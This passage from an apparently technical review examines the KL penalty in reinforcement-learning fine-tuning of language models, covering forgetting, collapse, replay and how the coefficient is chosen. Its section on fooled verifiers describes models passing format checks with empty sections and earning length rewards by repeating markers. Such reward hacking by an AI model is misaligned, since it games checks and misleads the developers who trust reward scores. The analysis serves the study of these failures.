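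These scores show that a developer can remove the penalty without large, widespread losses. They are weaker evidence of what the penalty would have added, because neither report gives results on the same tests for a run with the penalty. Most of the tests also reward careful reasoning, which the training taught. The MMLU-Pro comparison makes the training look especially good because it starts from a base model not yet trained to answer questions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 69.2. None of the tests in the table covers creative writing or translation, where more reasoning might not make up for lost capabilities.

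Mistral did find one kind of damage. In preliminary runs, responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, although the starting model was an instruction-tuned assistant. A checker that grades only the final answer does not penalise this. Mistral fixed this by translating 10% of its English problems into six other languages and adding a reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in one language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed languages, even with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek added a language reward when it trained R1, which slightly reduced performance.

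*APO* (2025) gives more direct evidence that removing the KL term can hurt retention. The researchers trained a vision-language model using GRPO with and without the term. The version without it scored higher at most training steps on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with images, but the penalized version was consistently better on general benchmarks. We would expect this trade-off if the penalty limits learning but protects other abilities, and it fits the perception losses that RECAP's audit found in released reasoning models.

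Later in training, though, the unpenalized model's MathVista score began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The researchers attribute this to forgetting as well. The unpenalized run could also have become unstable, in which case instability would explain part of the gap on general benchmarks too.

### When training collapses without it

In several experiments, the penalty mattered mainly because it kept training from breaking down. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a KL term, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented collapse. A penalty that weak would barely change the theoretical optimum, so it probably helped by changing the path that training took.

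*GUI-Libra* (2026) studied agents trained to operate graphical interfaces with rewards that can verify only part of what makes an action right. Without the KL penalty, the agents' outputs became much less varied. Their scores on recorded steps also predicted live task completion less well, with a correlation of 0.63, significantly weaker than with the penalty.

The KL penalty doesn't always help stability. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a beta of 0.04 led to about 200 steps of very long and often nonsensical responses. Training with a beta of 0.001 was much steadier.

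Instability makes it hard to tell how the penalty affects retention, as with Lai and colleagues' restarted runs. A fair test would stabilize training another way, such as with a lower learning rate, before comparing different values of beta.

### Problems solved and then lost

Training can also damage abilities on the task it is meant to improve. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on difficult problems with images, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Validation accuracy rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but the number of problems the model had solved at an earlier check and now got wrong kept rising. Late in the run, the model had solved about 500 problems at least once but was getting roughly 190 of them wrong. Qin, Yang and colleagues call this flow of problems into and out of the solved set correct-set turnover.

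Part of the cause is that, under GRPO, a problem stops contributing to the reward part of the update once all eight sampled responses are correct. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters, and the reward doesn't counteract any resulting decline on the solved problem until the model gets it wrong during training.

When the researchers brought back problems on which all eight responses had been correct, 21% of the reviews contained at least one wrong response. Some of this is chance, since an unchanged model that solves a problem 97% of the time will make at least one mistake in eight tries about 22% of the time. The count of 190 has a similar weakness, because a single lucky answer is enough for a problem to count as once solved.

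Qin and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a larger sample. They drew 64 responses to each of 700 validation problems before and after training. Average accuracy rose from 26.9% to 48.6%, but accuracy fell on 13% of the problems. The original model had never solved 240 of the problems, so their accuracy couldn't fall. Among the other 460, about 20% got worse. Chance still accounts for some of these cases. Among the problems that the original model solved more than 90% of the time, one in eight counted as worse, although average accuracy across this whole group fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%.

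In a controlled comparison, they also started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below its level with immediate review. Sampling noise would affect both groups, so this is good evidence that the loss is real.

Their remedy, ReMind, is a form of replay that keeps a queue of mastered problems and puts some of them back into the batch every five steps. Problems that the model now gets wrong go back in the queue. Reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts, and the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 64.1. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems reached 62.9, so about 70% of the gain came from seeing old problems again, regardless of how they were chosen. With ReMind, 10% of the validation problems ended below their original accuracy,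 compared with 13% without it.

No GRPO run in this comparison used the standard KL penalty, so the results don't show whether it would have helped. In principle it could, because a penalty in the loss still produces a gradient when all eight responses are correct, and here it would apply to the relevant prompts. But a penalty toward the original model could preserve performance only on problems that model already solved reliably. Preserving performance on newly solved problems would require a more recent reference model.

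The nearest comparison is MCPO, which uses a KL term to limit drift on mastered problems and also gives more weight to problems the model mostly gets right. It averaged 61.3, a point above plain GRPO and well below ReMind.

### Verifiers that can be fooled

Removing the penalty is safe against exploitation only if the checker is hard to fool, and rule-based checkers have loopholes too. In the visual-spatial experiments, the researchers wanted the model to write down its observations before answering, and they used a rule to check the format. Some responses passed with an empty observation section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by repeating the section markers with nothing useful inside. Models used as judges can be even easier to fool, as the weak mathematics judge in the gradient regularization experiments showed.

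A developer whose checker accepts some wrong answers should not necessarily restore the KL penalty. *Wrong the Same Way* points out that when the checker either accepts or rejects an answer, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio of right to wrong answers among those it accepts. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 27% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts (an exploit) 3% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum gives correct answers 90% of the time and exploits 10% of the time. Raising beta to 0.5 lowers exploits to 7.6% but also lowers correct answers to 68%, so one in ten accepted answers is still an exploit.

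Real training departs from this optimum because all prompts share the same parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* demonstrates this with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. In the shared case, the figure ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, but with a learning rate three times higher, it rose in every run, by 60 percentage points on average.

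The experiment is far smaller than real training, but the mechanism is plausible. A model that learns an exploit earns reward on every prompt if the exploit works everywhere, but loses reward on all the other prompts if it works on only one. Leaving the observation section empty works everywhere because the format rule is the same for every question. Fixing a checker error that allows such an exploit should therefore help more than fixing many isolated errors. In the same experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

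### What a single coefficient hides

The most common mistake is choosing beta by the score on the training task. Hu and colleagues compared their KL settings on reasoning benchmarks. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained a translation model, judged a beta of zero by response length and translation quality. The satellite-imagery researchers compared betas of 0.001 and 0.04 on their own tasks and found the smaller value better on three of four scores.

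Choosing beta only by performance on the training task favours small values, whatever happens to the model's other abilities. With an accurate reward, lowering beta can only raise the expected reward at the optimum, so the search will tend to end near zero unless training becomes unstable. This result shows that the penalty slows learning, which its supporters already accept. It does not test their claim that the penalty preserves the model's other abilities.

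Another mistake is to report one KL figure, usually the average drift on training prompts, as if it measured both risks. To judge exploitation, a developer can compare that figure with the drift at which the gold reward peaked in earlier runs with the same reward model. But the same amount of drift may cause serious forgetting on one task and no harm on another. A separate measurement on general prompts would be more useful for detecting forgetting, and it needn't involve the extra compute that Mistral objected to. Before training, the developer can have the reference model answer a fixed set of prompts, store the responses with their log-probabilities, and then delete the model from memory. Periodically scoring those responses with the current policy gives an estimate of the forward KL, the direction better suited to measuring retention.

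The coefficient is also hard to interpret unless a paper names the reference policy. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a beta of 0.04, the same value that the satellite-imagery paper gives as its original default. But *Target Policy Optimization* trained small models from scratch, with no earlier model to preserve, and penalized distance from the policy that had just generated the responses. Setting beta to zero made training collapse when rewards were sparse. That is evidence for limiting the size of each update rather than for staying close to a pretrained model, but a reader who saw only "GRPO, beta 0.04" could easily confuse the two.

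A printed formula can be misleading in the same way. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on reasoning with software tools, includes a KL term in its training loss but lists the coefficient as 0.0 in its settings table. It also says that clipping prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy, which clipping alone can't guarantee.

Finally, effects credited to the KL term can come from other parts of the pipeline. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributes to its narrow training on reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly 200,000 of them unrelated to reasoning. It then used learned reward models for general prompts in only the last 400 of 1,700 reinforcement learning steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Much of R1's broader ability therefore comes from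 the added data, and limiting training on the reward models did much to protect it against exploitation.

The same problem arises with the smaller Magistral model, which was trained without a KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning began, Mistral made general instruction data 10% of the model's fine-tuning set to preserve abilities other than reasoning. If that model kept its general skills, that wouldn't be evidence that reinforcement learning without a penalty is safe by itself. Likewise, a developer who copies DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 without the general data and the early cutoff shouldn't expect the same protection.
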